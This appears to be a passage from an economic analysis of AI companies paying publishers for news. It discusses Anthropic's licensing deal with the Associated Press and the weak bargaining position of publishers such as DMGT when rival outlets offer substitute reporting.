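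The Associated Press deal is better evidence that an AI company will pay for fresh information. Anthropic had refused such deals because it considered its crawling to be fair use. The agreement allowed its assistant, Claude, to show AP's results live, with credit, on the night of the US midterm elections. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), which cites the trade magazine Adweek, says that a lack of current news had limited Claude's answers and that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force it to negotiate. Blocking may have helped bring about the deal, but live election results would be valuable to Anthropic anyway, because few organisations collect them and they are of little use a day later. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have made it more eager to show that it pays for news.

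It is unclear how long AI companies will keep signing large deals. According to Pachal, one publishing executive told a London meeting that talks had almost stopped, and a media consultant considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Yet new agreements with Reach, CNN and Condé Nast have been reported since September. AI companies seem to be choosing fewer publishers, and Reach's deal suggests that Google, at least, will still pay for British popular newspapers. Meta could be another buyer, because British users of Muse will ask about local news and sport, but it already licenses News Corp's British titles.

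Substitutes are therefore DMGT's main problem. Suppose an AI company earns 1p from an answer that uses the Mail's hospital report and 0.9p from one that uses a rival's version. It should pay the Mail at most 0.1p, however much the original reporting cost. If the BBC has a free article that serves just as well, the Mail's report is worth almost nothing to the AI company.

The Mail can charge more for an exclusive only until other newspapers rewrite it. DMGT could therefore charge more for immediate access to its exclusives than for its archive. New Scientist's articles may also be easier to sell than the magazine's size suggests, because fewer publications explain new research well than report on celebrities.
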